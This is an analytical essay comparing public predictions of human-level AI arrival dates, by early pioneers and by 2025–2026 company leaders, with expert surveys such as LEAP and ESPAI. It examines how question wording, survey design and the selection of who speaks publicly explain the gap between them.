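The poll is much weaker evidence about the 1950s and 1960s, when most of the famous predictions were made. By 1972 researchers had seen setbacks. An official report in 1966 found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government cancelled its funding for such work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had serious limits. Someone who answered "50 years" in 1972 might well have said "20 years" in 1962. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey that could settle this, and Grace allows that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning.

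Several histories of the field suggest that early AI researchers were as optimistic as their famous predictions. After reading them, Muehlhauser had the impression that some of the earliest researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that when John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, he hoped to have a machine with full intelligence within ten years, an aim Moravec called "then-plausible". Other authors explain why such a goal seemed plausible. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the first AI researchers believed a program able to master chess would have mastered the core of human intelligence. According to Harvey Newquist, most researchers also expected to find out how people think within a few years. Daniel Crevier wrote that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s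 that their schedule had been far ahead of reality, which implies that they had shared that schedule.

These accounts were written long afterwards and are mainly about the founders. Powell observes that the earliest histories of AI, including Crevier's and McCorduck's, came from insiders who tended to celebrate the field's pioneers. A historian who relies on the recollections of Minsky, McCarthy and their students may mistake that circle's optimism for the mood of everyone in the field.

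Not everyone was optimistic at the time. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, that his picture of what computers could do was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that existing computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it. Shannon told the same panel about a friend's chart that ranked computer scientists by how close they thought machines were to thinking. It ran from people who regarded computers as glorified slide rules to people who believed computers were nearly thinking already.

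Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how soon human-level AI might come, so most researchers left no record of their opinion. He thinks it possible that most of these researchers were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and had less reason to write about the question.

Most likely, optimism was common among the few dozen people closest to the founders around 1960 but had become a minority view in a larger field by 1972. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from people revising their views and how much from newcomers who had never been optimistic. Good is one of the few people whose predictions can be followed over the period. In 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1970 he thought his ultraintelligent machine was about 24 years away. If others revised their views as little as he did, most of Michie's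 respondents would have been cautious in 1960 too, but one man's predictions are weak evidence.

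## How wide is the gap in 2025 and 2026?

The chief executives of the leading AI companies now expect human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median expert in the best recent survey. That is twice the gap AI Impacts reported in 2015, and about as wide as the gap between Michie's respondents and the famous optimists. But the two groups are poorly matched, since one is four executives and the other is several hundred economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people in the AI industry. The date in another recent survey, mostly of people early in AI careers, is only about two years later than the executives'.

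### The panel and the company leaders

LEAP, the monthly panel that produced the 2050 date, covers a much wider range of people than earlier surveys. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and most of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

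Murphy and colleagues' first results, published in 2025, compared the panel's forecasts with predictions by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They concluded that the median expert expected significantly less progress than these leaders. The comparison used several questions about AI's abilities and effects, not a date for AGI. One question described rapid progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any software engineer and compressing years of research into days or weeks. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose this as the best description of 2030, though critics disputed how to interpret that number.

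On another question, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends would suggest. Amodei had said that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He and the panel clearly disagreed, but they were forecasting different quantities, and "could" is weaker than a median forecast. The 2025 comparison therefore shows which side expected more from AI, but not how many years separated them.

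### How the leaders' dates have moved

The table gives an earlier and a later prediction from each leader. Some of the wording comes from a collection of AI predictions that the blogger jessicata compiles each year.

| Speaker | When | What he predicted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2024 | AI exceeding "any single human" | End of 2025 |
| Musk | 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, or else 2026 "for sure" |
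| Amodei | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling continues |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | "during this president's term", so by January 2029 |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Models that can do things people cannot | 2030 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | AI with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" | 2030 to 2035, "possibly the lower end" |
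| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Amodei's predicted date has slipped by about a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that his "country of geniuses" was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power "for only a year or two longer". By September he was arguing for a slowdown, saying that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He gave no date for such models, but a one-year delay matters most to someone who expects them soon.

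Hassabis has moved in the opposite direction. According to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away, give or take a year. By October his estimate was two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) also reports the October estimate in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The midpoint of his range moved from early 2033 to spring 2029 in fourteen months.

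His estimates varied within 2025, though. Elsewhere that year, he suggested judging AGI by whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and said that was "probably like 3-5 years away". A reporter could have quoted him that year as expecting AGI in three years or in ten.

In 2025, Amodei and Hassabis gave dates about six years apart. The midpoints of their latest ranges are just over a year apart. Altman's two remarks could reflect the same belief, since someone who thinks AGI will "probably" exist by January 2029 might well be very surprised if there were no superhuman models by 2030. Musk, by contrast, postponed his deadline by a year. He has also put the chance that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

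If we take each man's later prediction, and the middle of any range, Musk's date is the end of 2026, Amodei's is the end of 2027, Hassabis's is spring 2029 and Altman's is 2030. The median is roughly 2028, but the four describe different things, and Altman and Musk may have changed their minds since 2025.

### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, did include an AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

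- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same results defines the system differently, as one that exceeds the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This bar is higher in one respect, because beating the best professional is harder than beating nine in ten. If respondents had the footnote's definition in mind, their dates for the main definition would probably be somewhat earlier.

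Respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, and their median date was 2047.

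The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. Company leaders do not usually exclude that possibility when they name a date, so the comparison also needs an overall date from the panel. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional 50% and 75% points, which fall in 2050 and 2065, so the overall 50% date is about 2057.

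This date is approximate because it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The experts' answers suggest a curve that flattens over time, since the probability takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and then 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%. A smooth curve with that shape would reach 62.5% perhaps a year earlier than the straight line does.

A more serious problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 45%, and their conditional dates are 2050, 2070 and 2040. The medians are 80% and 2050, so the shortcut would give a date a few years after 2050. But the first forecaster's overall date is just after 2050, the second's is after 2070, and the third's chance never reaches 50% this century, so the true median of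 their overall dates is after 2070. The shortcut works much better if the people who doubt that AGI will come also expect it latest, which seems likely.

The wording of the question may also make the forecasts somewhat later. Respondents were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and experts could keep arguing about that for some time after a system met the definition.

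### Are there newer survey dates?

LEAP's next two waves do not seem to have updated the AGI date, as the reports on them give no new one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. Many of the questions in both waves asked panellists to suppose that progress by 2030 would be slow or rapid, and then to forecast outcomes such as deaths from disease or losses from cybercrime.

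The panel's general expectations have risen modestly. In Waves 1 and 8, it forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes can't be converted into years. In roughly the same period, Hassabis shortened his estimate from "five to 10 years" to "within five".

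The latest published arrival date from ESPAI, the survey of authors at leading AI venues, is 2047, from its 2023 round. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but in late 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) also relies on the 2023 figure.

That figure may be badly out of date. The equivalent date in the 2022 round was 13 years later, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* attributes the change to researchers' surprise at the success of ChatGPT and other language models. If one year of progress could move the median by 13 years, three more years could have moved it substantially again. The company leaders' latest dates are from 2025 and 2026, so the survey's age may explain part of the gap between them and ESPAI.

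### Two years or twenty-nine

At least one recent survey gives an early date. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this combination of views as fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. It describes the respondents as, roughly, junior AI professionals. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

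Sources differ on what these respondents were predicting. Epoch AI says the definition was the same as ESPAI's, which covers every task, seemingly including physical ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Either definition is at least as demanding as the one most company leaders have in mind, yet the respondents' date is almost as early as the leaders'.

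The next table compares each survey with the leaders' median of 2028.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on AI progress in 2025 | Mostly junior AI professionals | 2030 | 2 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at AI venues | 2047 | 19 |
| LEAP, 2026, if AGI comes before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 | 19 |
| LEAP, 2026, if AGI comes before 2100 | Experts | 2050 | 22 |
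| LEAP, 2026, overall | Experts | About 2057 | 29 |

The 22-year gap between leaders and experts is more than double the ten-year gap AI Impacts reported in 2015, and roughly four to six times the gap of three and a half to six years that its data support after correction. The gap has grown even more relative to the length of the forecasts. In 2015, AGI researchers' statements put human-level AI about 18 years away, so a survey date ten years later would have been about one and a half times as far away. In 2026, the leaders' median is about two years away and LEAP's conditional median is 24 years away, twelve times as far.

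The four leaders' dates are already so near that even if all of them announced that AGI would arrive tomorrow, the gap would widen by less than two years. Nearly all future change in the gap will have to come from the surveys or from the leaders postponing their dates.

None of these figures comes from a matched comparison like the one AI Impacts attempted. All four speakers run companies trying to build AGI, while more than half of the experts on the panel are economists or work on policy.

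In the older statements, AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by 18 years. If company leaders and the panel differed by as much today, that would account for all but four years of the 22-year gap. There is no good reason to expect the same figure now, since it came from two small groups talking about dates decades away. But it shows that a difference between groups could plausibly account for most of the gap.

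A closer comparison would be between the leaders and the 20 LEAP members who work at leading AI companies, but the main Wave 8 results give a single median for all experts. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between types of expert in the first three waves, which is some evidence that a date from industry members alone would not be close to 2028. However, most of the industry members do not work at leading AI companies, and none of the comparisons published for those waves covered AGI dates.

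The difference is much smaller for a narrower milestone. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In Wave 8, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser publicly predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, roughly three and a half years before the experts' date. He gave no success rate, and models reach a lower success rate on tasks of a given length before they reach a higher one, so even this small difference may partly come from the wording.

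### Public statements with later dates

jessicata's collection of dozens of predictions from 2025 includes many early ones from people other than the four chief executives. Some do not run AI companies, and others, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, are better known as researchers. Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz chose 2031 as his median date for a typical definition of AGI, but said he would have no right to be surprised if it came in 2028. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, thought it would take three to seven years to automate the work of engineers who implement and test research ideas, which is only one part of what people do.

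Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, was more doubtful. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years, so his median date must be later than 2035. This forecast is cautious for the collection, but the median LEAP expert's overall chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20%. Erdil was therefore more optimistic than the panel, even though he was predicting something at least as demanding. Public statements can disagree widely and still mostly give earlier dates than the survey.

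Many doubters give no arrival date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of 2025. Daniel Jeffries, a commentator, said that AI would not be doing any job a human can do in the next year or two. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029. Like Kapor's side of the bet with Kurzweil, these statements cannot affect a median of arrival dates, although the people who made them clearly do not share Musk's timeline.

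The range of sceptics' views has probably shifted too. In its review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours says that even many sceptics now concede that AGI could arrive within 20 years, which means by the mid-2040s, shortly before the LEAP experts' conditional median. Conceding that AGI could arrive by then is a much weaker claim than giving it a 50% chance, so this does not show that the sceptics' median is in the 2040s.

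No recent collection of public statements is good enough to give a median. The blogger jessicata calls one such list a "convenience sample" and prefers specific predictions about the near future because they are quicker to check. The list groups predictions by the year they refer to, so Jeffries's denial appears under 2027 alongside Anthropic's forecast of AI that matches Nobel Prize winners. Using the headings as arrival dates would count that denial as a forecast of early arrival. Many entries, such as those on data centre size or the number of robots at a Chinese New Year gala, are not about human-level AI.

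AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks only 11 predictions, which it calls the "loudest". Choosing them for loudness is useful for holding famous people to account, but it would probably introduce the same bias that a comparison with surveys is meant to detect.

A larger collection would also have to deal with predictions that don't define what they predict. The last of the nine forecasts in the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it has no definition, unlike LEAP's date, and asks how anyone will score it a year later. A researcher could record the year, but would have to guess whether to group it with Legg's 2028, Erdil's remote work or Musk's machine that is smarter than any human at anything.

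## Are speakers and survey respondents answering the same question?

Speakers and survey respondents often answer different questions, and the differences can shift a date by a few years to several decades. Most of these differences make public statements look earlier than survey answers, so they could produce a gap even between people with the same beliefs. At least one, the way AI Impacts coded its statements, has the opposite effect and hides part of the gap. The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from the 2023 ESPAI, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to different versions of the same question.

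### A small chance or an even chance

The 2023 ESPAI gave 2027 as the date for a 10% chance and 2047 for a 50% chance. A speaker who warns about the first date and a survey respondent who gives the second can therefore differ by 20 years while holding the same belief. The gap grows with uncertainty. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116, a gap of 79 years.

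How far this explains a gap depends on the speaker's words. "Could", "might" and "as soon as" can mean a chance of only 10%. But "will" and "probably" imply a chance above 50%, so recording the stated date as the speaker's median makes their forecast look later than it is. For example, someone who is 80% sure that AI will arrive by 2030 has a median date before 2030.

Most of the company leaders' predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) are confident. Altman said "probably" and Amodei said "we will have". Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is the kind of date surveys record. Giving the date for a small chance of AGI rather than an even one can therefore explain why warnings and headlines differ from surveys, but it does little to explain why company leaders' predictions do.

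### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues split their 2,778 respondents at random between two questions that look nearly equivalent. In one group, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both definitions, the researchers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

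Earlier rounds of the survey included the same pair of questions.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Respondents got one of the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The 69-year difference in the last row must therefore come from the questions or from what surrounded them. The order of the dates is also odd. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job.

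Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of difficulties. Respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or taken the occupation question to be about when employers would actually replace people.

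The physical-work explanation fits poorly with the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Management and the arts were also in the top five. These are mostly desk jobs, although AI researchers may have thought of their own jobs first.

The adoption explanation has some accidental support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, which is exactly what the question told people to ignore. If reviewers can make this mistake, so can a respondent in a hurry. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, so the mistake may not have been a human one.)

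The 2116 date is not very reliable. Many respondents gave probabilities only for about the next 50 years, so the later part of their curves is extrapolated. Earlier summaries of the survey showed only the answers to the task question, but Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073.

Public speakers choose their own definitions, and often choose easier ones than either of these. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The ESPAI's date of 2047 covers every task that any worker does, not only AI research, so the 20-year gap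 between the two dates does not by itself show a disagreement.

A speaker can also choose a definition that is harder to meet. In August 2025 a social media user predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied that this was about right. His reply was about jobs actually being replaced, so the closer survey date is 2116. Comparing 2030 with the survey date of 2047 instead makes the gap look far smaller.

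*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes three events that a forecast may date: when a capability first exists, when ordinary products and work use it, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists typically forecast the first and economists the last. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. The delay could be much shorter for AI, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

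However, an easier definition does not always lead to an earlier date. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to satisfy than "every task". But the median expert's date was 2050, three years later than the ESPAI's, even though the ESPAI respondents answered two and a half years earlier. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered more than the definition here.

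### Naming a year or naming a probability

Within both questions, Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents either to name years or to give probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers from those who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, 17 years away, while answers from those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 falls between the two because it gives both groups equal weight.

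These answers are inconsistent. The respondents who named years put the chance at 50% after 17 years, while those who named probabilities put it below 50% even after 20. The groups were large and randomly assigned, so a real difference of opinion between them is unlikely, and many respondents therefore probably had no settled median date in mind. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

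People who predict in public usually name a year, so the fairest comparison is with survey respondents who also named years. Among those respondents, the ESPAI date is 2040 instead of 2047. Seven years of any gap between public statements and the usual ESPAI date may therefore arise because half of the respondents were asked for probabilities instead of years. The LEAP date for AGI needs no such adjustment because the panellists estimated a year.

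### Predictions that leave no date

The original MIRI dataset recorded the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a single prediction for 2029. On a survey form, Kapor would have had to give a later year or say "never", so the median of their two answers would have been later than 2029.

A careful collector can avoid this by recording both sides, but AI Impacts also describes a version that is much harder to avoid. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The others have no reason to mention it, so a collector will find no predictions from them.

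The effect can be large. If the ten authors' dates fall one per decade, in 2005, 2015 and so on to 2095, their median is 2050. Only the five authors with the earliest dates mention AI, and if they give their own dates, the recorded median is 2025. That is 25 years too early, even though every author was sincere and the collector found everything in print.

The result changes if those five authors merely describe 2050 as a world with AI. A collector would then record 2050 for each of them, and the median would be right only by coincidence. If the same ten people had written about 2030, three would have mentioned AI and the recorded median would have been 2030. If they had written about 2080, eight would have mentioned it and the median would have been 2080. In each case, the recorded date depends on the year the books describe and hardly at all on what the authors believe.

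### Years that are too late

The books about 2080 show that a collection can also make speakers look too cautious, and the minPY coding can do the same. If a radio host asks someone whose median date is 2030 whether AI will exist by 2060, that person can truthfully say yes. The coder then enters 2060, which is 30 years later than the same person's survey answer.

AI Impacts warned that survey dates are often a person's actual median, while a statement may contain a later year that the speaker happened to be discussing. It concluded that its graph of minPY dates gives an upper bound on when people expect AI. This holds only for people included in the graph. Kapor and the five silent authors are not in it and expected AI later than the people who are, so adding them would move the median later again.

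The coding rule makes a noticeable difference, since the median minPY is seven years later than the median of Armstrong's dates. But that gap is for the whole collection, which includes statements made decades before the surveys, so it could be larger or smaller in the matched groups.

A speaker's true median should lie between their minPY and the other date that AI Impacts coded, their maximum improbable year. The median minPY is 2037 and the median maximum improbable year is 2033, so if every speaker had supplied both dates, using minPY would put the group's median at most four years too late. Some speakers supplied only one, so the error could be larger.

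### The LEAP scenario question

Surveys can also fail to measure what their organisers intend. The ESPAI team tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, according to AI Impacts, but the wording still greatly affected the answers. In their first report, LEAP's organisers misdescribed what they had asked.

The panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these numbers as probabilities, which made it seem that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

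Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist may be 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and would answer 30% either way.

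*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows how far a panellist's probability for an outcome can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. In a simplified version of the example, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. She should therefore expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The organisers scored forecasts by squared error, which makes this her best answer. If they had scored by the absolute size of the error, her best answer would have been 20%.

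The published number reveals little about how likely panellists think rapid progress is. If a panellist with the same expectations about her colleagues answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Another panellist might report the most likely result of the vote. If he thought rapid progress probably wouldn't happen, and that 23% of the panel would choose it anyway, he would also answer 23%, even if he gave it a 45% chance.

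Many panellists probably gave their own probability without doing this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel who had relied on the result in an argument with Bouchard, admitted that he had misunderstood it.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. People in 2030 may disagree about which description came true, but the organisers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, also of the institute, argued that the wording usefully separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what they expect the other panellists to say. titotal accepted that some questions need scorable answers, but replied that one number cannot separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. The suggested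 remedy was to also ask for the probability directly.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. This seems right, but few of the report's questions dealt with AI progress in general, and the one affected by the mistake was the most direct evidence readers had of whether experts expected a transformation by 2030.

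Bouchard also objected to the three descriptions. Even in the slow-progress one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Because the panellists were offered no slower option, they may have come to see considerable progress as the minimum.

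Murphy replied that anything slower would still match "slow" best, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that the effect was strong, because respondents did not seem to treat the slow scenario as hard to reach. Bouchard answered that only a second version of the question could settle this. The way a question is asked can change the answers a lot. In the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds next to examples such as being struck by lightning.

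If Bouchard is right about the descriptions, the panel expected less progress than its answers suggest, and so differed more from company leaders than it seemed to. The confusion between votes and probabilities could move the result either way. That confusion does not affect the panel's 2050 date for AGI, because the institute asked for a probability and a year, although the event it asked about was again an agreement among panellists.

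### How much of the gap could come from wording?

Differences in wording could explain the entire gap in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison. After correction, the gap is only about three and a half to six years, and choosing between two reasonable rules for coding the statements moves their median date by seven years. But wording causes errors in both directions, so the true gap could also be larger.

In 2026, the company leaders' median date is 19 years earlier than the ESPAI's 2047. Comparing the leaders only with respondents who named years shrinks the gap by seven years. The leaders also use definitions that are easier to meet, which might explain several more years, but nobody has asked the ESPAI's respondents about those definitions, so the amount is unknown.

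Wording explains less of the 22-year gap between the leaders and the LEAP experts, because the panellists estimated a year and the definition of AGI already left out physical work. Most of that gap probably has another cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AI, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

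These effects also undermine how AI Impacts used the gap, which was to measure publication bias toward early dates. AI Impacts said it knew of no other reason for surveys and statements to differ. That was too strong even without the later ESPAI experiments, because its own warning about minPY describes another reason. A measured gap of five years could reflect a 12-year bias that the coding reduced by seven years, or it could come entirely from differences in wording, with no bias.

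## Does the gap come from who chooses to speak?

The gap probably comes in part from who chooses to speak. Public statements and surveys can differ by decades even if everyone says what they believe, because the people who speak may not be typical of their field. There is good evidence that dates differ widely between groups, but much less that, within a group, people who volunteer a date expect AI sooner than those who keep quiet, which is the bias AI Impacts wanted to measure.

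### Why speakers might expect AI sooner

People tend to state views that they think others lack. AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably does not reflect what most people think. Someone who expects AI at about the same time as everyone else has little reason to write an article about it, but someone who expects it in 500 years has as much reason as someone who expects it in five. AI Impacts therefore expected this tendency to favour very late predictions as well as very early ones. The tendency alone could widen the range of dates on the public record without moving the median.

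A second argument applies only to early dates. People worry more about an event as it gets closer, so someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about its effects than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably also prefer more worrying books.

The third argument is about who becomes an expert. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's view of AI depends partly on knowledge and partly on things like general optimism and how they read the history of technology. People who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of these are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose a thousand students each guess when AI will arrive, and their guesses are too early as often as they are too late. If the hundred students with the earliest guesses become AI researchers, the field will expect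 AI too soon, even though none of them reasoned badly.

This last kind of selection happens years before anybody asks for a date, so it affects surveys as well. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. The same two groups made most of the public statements. AI Impacts concluded that the dates from both sources were probably too early, "by roughly decades".

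### A gap between honest people

An invented example shows how much the first two arguments could matter. Suppose a field has 100 researchers with the following expectations and willingness to speak in public.

| Years until AI | Researchers | Share who speak publicly | Expected number of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 45 | 35 | 4% | 1.4 |
| 90 | 20 | 6% | 1.2 |

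The researchers who expect AI soonest speak publicly most often. Those who expect it in 90 years speak slightly more often than those who expect it in 45, because their view is more unusual.

If all 100 people answered a survey, the median would be 45 years, since only 45 of them expect AI within 25 years. The median among those who speak publicly is 25 years. (In a field ten times as large, there would be 91 speakers. Forty would say 10 years and the next 25 would say 25, so the middle speaker, the 46th, would say 25.) The two medians differ by 20 years even though everyone who speaks gives their real view.

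This can be corrected by counting each speaker together with the silent people who agree with them. Each speaker who says 10 years then counts as five researchers, and each who says 45 counts as 25. This recovers the original 100, but in practice nobody knows the rates at which people with different views speak. Adding 20 years to each speaker's date would not correct the problem, because the speakers already give the dates they believe.

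Whether there is a gap depends on the rates at which different researchers speak. If researchers at both extremes instead spoke at a rate of 20% and everyone else at 5%, as the first argument alone might suggest, there would be 11 speakers on average, and their median would be 45 years, the same as in the survey. The public debate would still look far more divided than the field, because eight of the 11 speakers would hold one of the extreme views, compared with 40 of the 100 researchers.

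### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The third argument has the most supporting data, chiefly the 18-year difference between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of 13) gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher.

Selection is only one possible reason. AGI researchers may also be overconfident about their own project, as planners often are. Or they may be better informed, and see progress that others will notice later. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, but could not tell how large a part it played. The explanation matters because expertise would be a reason to trust AGI researchers more than others, while selection and overconfidence would be reasons to trust them less.

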